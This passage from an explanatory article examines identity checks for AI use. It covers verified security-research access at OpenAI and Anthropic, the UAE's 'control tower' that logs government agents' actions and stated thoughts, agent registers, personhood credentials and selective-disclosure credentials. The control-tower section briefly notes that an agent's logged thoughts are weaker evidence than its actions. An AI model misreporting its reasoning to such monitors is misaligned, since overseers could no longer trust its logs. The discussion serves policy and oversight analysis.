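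Anthropic's new privacy policy was not a response to the directive. Anthropic published it on 8 June, four days before the directive, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*. The policy lets the company ask consumers to verify their age or identity in certain circumstances, which is much less than checking every user's nationality.

### Verified access for security work

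The best case for user checks comes from computer security. A defender may ask a model to find a flaw in a program and prove that it can be exploited, because she needs that proof to persuade her company to fix the flaw. An attacker can make an identical request, so a classifier that reads only the words must either block both or allow both. Knowing who is asking, and whose systems they may test, helps distinguish the two.

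OpenAI runs a verified access programme called Daybreak. According to OpenAI's support guidance, individuals need a paid plan, a physical security key and a successful identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check includes government ID. Without the key, a thief with a verified researcher's password would gain her access. Members may use the extra capabilities only on systems they own or have permission to test.

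Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review organisations for the highest. Besides identity, Anthropic considers an organisation's main business, whether its government could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A hospital's security team could therefore prove its identity and still be turned down because of the country it works in.

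Both companies can withdraw access, which is harder to do with an anonymous user who can open another account. OpenAI has already done so on a small scale, after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It invited the affected members to reapply but did not promise to restore their access. Its support staff cannot overturn a refusal or explain which checks led to it, though some applicants may try again. Anthropic publishes general reasons for refusal but describes no appeal procedure.

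### Registering agents

A government can most easily register the agents it runs itself. The United Arab Emirates wants agents to handle half of its federal sectors, services and processes within two years. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform for this on 25 November 2026. Every federal agent must connect to one monitoring centre, called the "control tower". Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* quotes Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, as saying that the centre logs every action and "every specific thought" of each agent. Other AI systems and people then audit the logs.

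Al Olama said the government had mapped all its services and ruled out AI for about 30% of them because the risk of a mistake was too high. *The currency of the future is trust* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, also quotes him calling effects on "human life and livelihood" a red line. That line will be hard to draw, because tax auditing is among the first uses and a wrong tax bill can force a small business to close.

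The control tower would make it easier to find out which ministry's agent changed a record, and to stop that agent. So far the only evidence of its value is the minister's description, since nobody has published audit results or a count of the errors it caught. The logged "thoughts" are weaker evidence than the logged actions, as any agent's account of itself would be. A citizen who disputes a decision would have to rely on records held by the government she is challenging.

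McMullen, who runs a company that sells security software for agents, proposes going further in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*. Every government AI agent would carry an identity and a limited, revocable permission, much like the token for Ana's train ticket, and an auditor could check the agent's record without relying on its supplier. She cites the Medicare breach as an example of why governments should hold such records themselves.

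Registration is harder when the agents belong to members of the public. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI suggested linking an agent's identifier to information about its user, much like a business registration, but keeping this optional in many situations to limit surveillance. A bank or shop could still require it before handling money or private data.

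The size of a register depends on what counts as one agent. If a million people each started ten agent sessions a day, a register of sessions would gain 10 million entries daily and record much of what those people did. A register of the companies that run agents might need only a few thousand entries, and the companies would keep the session records and disclose one when someone complained. A register of companies would collect far less, but it would depend on the companies answering honestly. The EU AI Act's database of high-risk systems is closer to a register of companies, because providers register a product and not each running copy, but it will not cover an agent that only buys train tickets.

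Registration also does not stop a fraudster from using an agent that poses as a person. To keep that agent out, a shop would have to make every customer prove they are human, which would extend the burden of registration to everyone.

### Proving that someone is human

Websites have long used puzzles, such as picking out traffic lights in a photograph, to keep software out, but these work less well as AI improves. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, describes an alternative in which a trusted organisation checks once that someone is a real person and gives them a digital credential. The design allows each person only one credential per issuer and prevents anyone from using it to track them across sites.

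Suppose a post office checks a woman's documents in person and puts a credential on her phone. When she joins a forum, the phone combines a secret in the credential with the forum's name to produce a number. The forum receives the same number whenever she returns, so if it bans her, she cannot rejoin with that credential. A dating site would receive a different number. Even if the post office, the forum and the dating site pooled their records, they could not use the numbers to connect her accounts.

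Such a credential limits how many accounts one person can control, but its holder can still lend it or let an agent use it. If ten organisations issued credentials, one person could hold ten. An operator who wanted 10,000 fake accounts would then need at least 1,000 real people to cooperate, whereas today software may be enough. That would make large frauds more expensive but have little effect on small ones. Adler and colleagues also suggest that a person could use the credential to show that an agent acts for a real human, which would link it to agent registration.

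The best-known working system is World, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It scans people's irises to check that they have not enrolled before. In March 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered it to temporarily stop collecting data in the country after complaints, including some about the enrolment of minors. Iris scans can include people who have no identity documents, but they must trust the scanner with biometric data they cannot change.

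### Does identification deter misuse?

Traceability and withdrawal are easier to demonstrate than deterrence. If the agent that entered the Medicare portal had signed its requests with an identifier, Services Australia could have learned whose agent it was by checking the portal's records. OpenAI concedes in the application form for *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a comparison of misuse by verified and unverified users.

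Some evidence comes from South Korea, which from 2007 required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. The country's communications regulator found that malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13% of all comments in the first year. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular Korean services, and the Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012. Insults are a poor guide to cyberattacks, which carry heavier penalties and involve more careful offenders, though those offenders are also better at using someone else's identity.

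Critics of identity checks also point to the documents that companies accumulate. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that Anthropic's checks may collect images of the user and of a government ID, including the ID number and date of birth. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the ID photographs of about 70,000 users, which the contractor held to review appeals about age. A right of appeal can thus require a company to keep documents that a privacy campaigner would want it to delete.

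### Proving one fact without showing the passport

Selective disclosure lets someone prove one fact from an official record without revealing the rest. Suppose a professional body has checked a security researcher's passport and employment, and issues her a credential with ten facts, including her name, date of birth, nationality, employer and qualification as a security tester. If an AI company needs to know only that she is qualified, she can prove that without revealing the other nine facts.

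1. For each fact, the professional body's software adds a long random string and calculates a short code from the two together.
2. The professional body signs the list of ten codes and sends Priya the list, the facts and the random strings.
3. Priya's phone sends the AI company the signed list, plus the fact "qualified security tester" and its random string.
4. The company calculates the code for that fact, finds it in the list and checks the signature.

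The company cannot read the other nine codes, and the random strings prevent it from guessing what they stand for. Without the strings, it could calculate codes for all of the roughly 36,500 dates in the past century and see which one matched the code for Priya's date of birth.

If she shows the same signed list to two companies, they could compare records and learn that they have the same customer. To prevent this, the professional body could issue her 50 single-use credentials, each with a different random string. More advanced cryptography can instead prove that a valid signature exists without showing it. Either way, a payment card or an unusual writing style can still reveal her identity.

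| Objection | What selective disclosure changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stores of sensitive data | The AI company need not hold her passport | The issuer's own records, and her stored prompts |
| Loss of anonymity | The company can check a fact without a name | Links through payments, reused credentials or content |
| People without documents | Nothing by itself | They still need an issuer that accepts other evidence |
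| Company criteria without appeal | She can see exactly which fact the company asked for | The company still chooses the fact and may refuse her |
| Models run privately | Nothing | No company stands between the user and the model |

A user's prompts may reveal more about them than a passport does. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate bypasses, and its cyber programme normally requires retention too. A company that knew only Priya's profession could still learn from her prompts which client's systems she was testing.

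Requiring proof of identity could exclude people who have no official proof, about 850 million by the World Bank's 2023 estimate. An issuer could instead accept a referee's word or a visit in person, much as American government services can use trusted referees, but someone has to pay for this. The cost is easier to justify for the few people who need dangerous cyber tools than for everyone who wants help with a letter.

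Privately run models weaken user checks most. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could reproduce the disputed results from Fable 5. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi models (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone with enough computing power can run one without an account. According to Biometric Update, a provider cannot recall weights once they have left its control. A user check therefore limits access only to capabilities that people can't yet get elsewhere. Registration and proof of being human are less affected, because the bank or shop does the checking, whatever model the visitor runs.

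Biometric Update also describes a proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University that would give developers extra duties, including restricting who gets access, only where a model has serious cyber capability and someone could foreseeably misuse it. Most uses of AI would remain free of identity checks. The proposal would not settle who hears Priya's complaint if a company rejects her. An outside reviewer could examine the company's reasons without seeing her passport, provided the company had to record which fact it found missing.

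With better identity technology, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running during the June suspension for anyone with a credential showing only "US citizen or permanent resident", without learning their names. The directive would then have caused much less disruption in the United States, so there might have been less pressure to lift it. Foreign users would have stayed locked out because of a flaw unrelated to their nationality.
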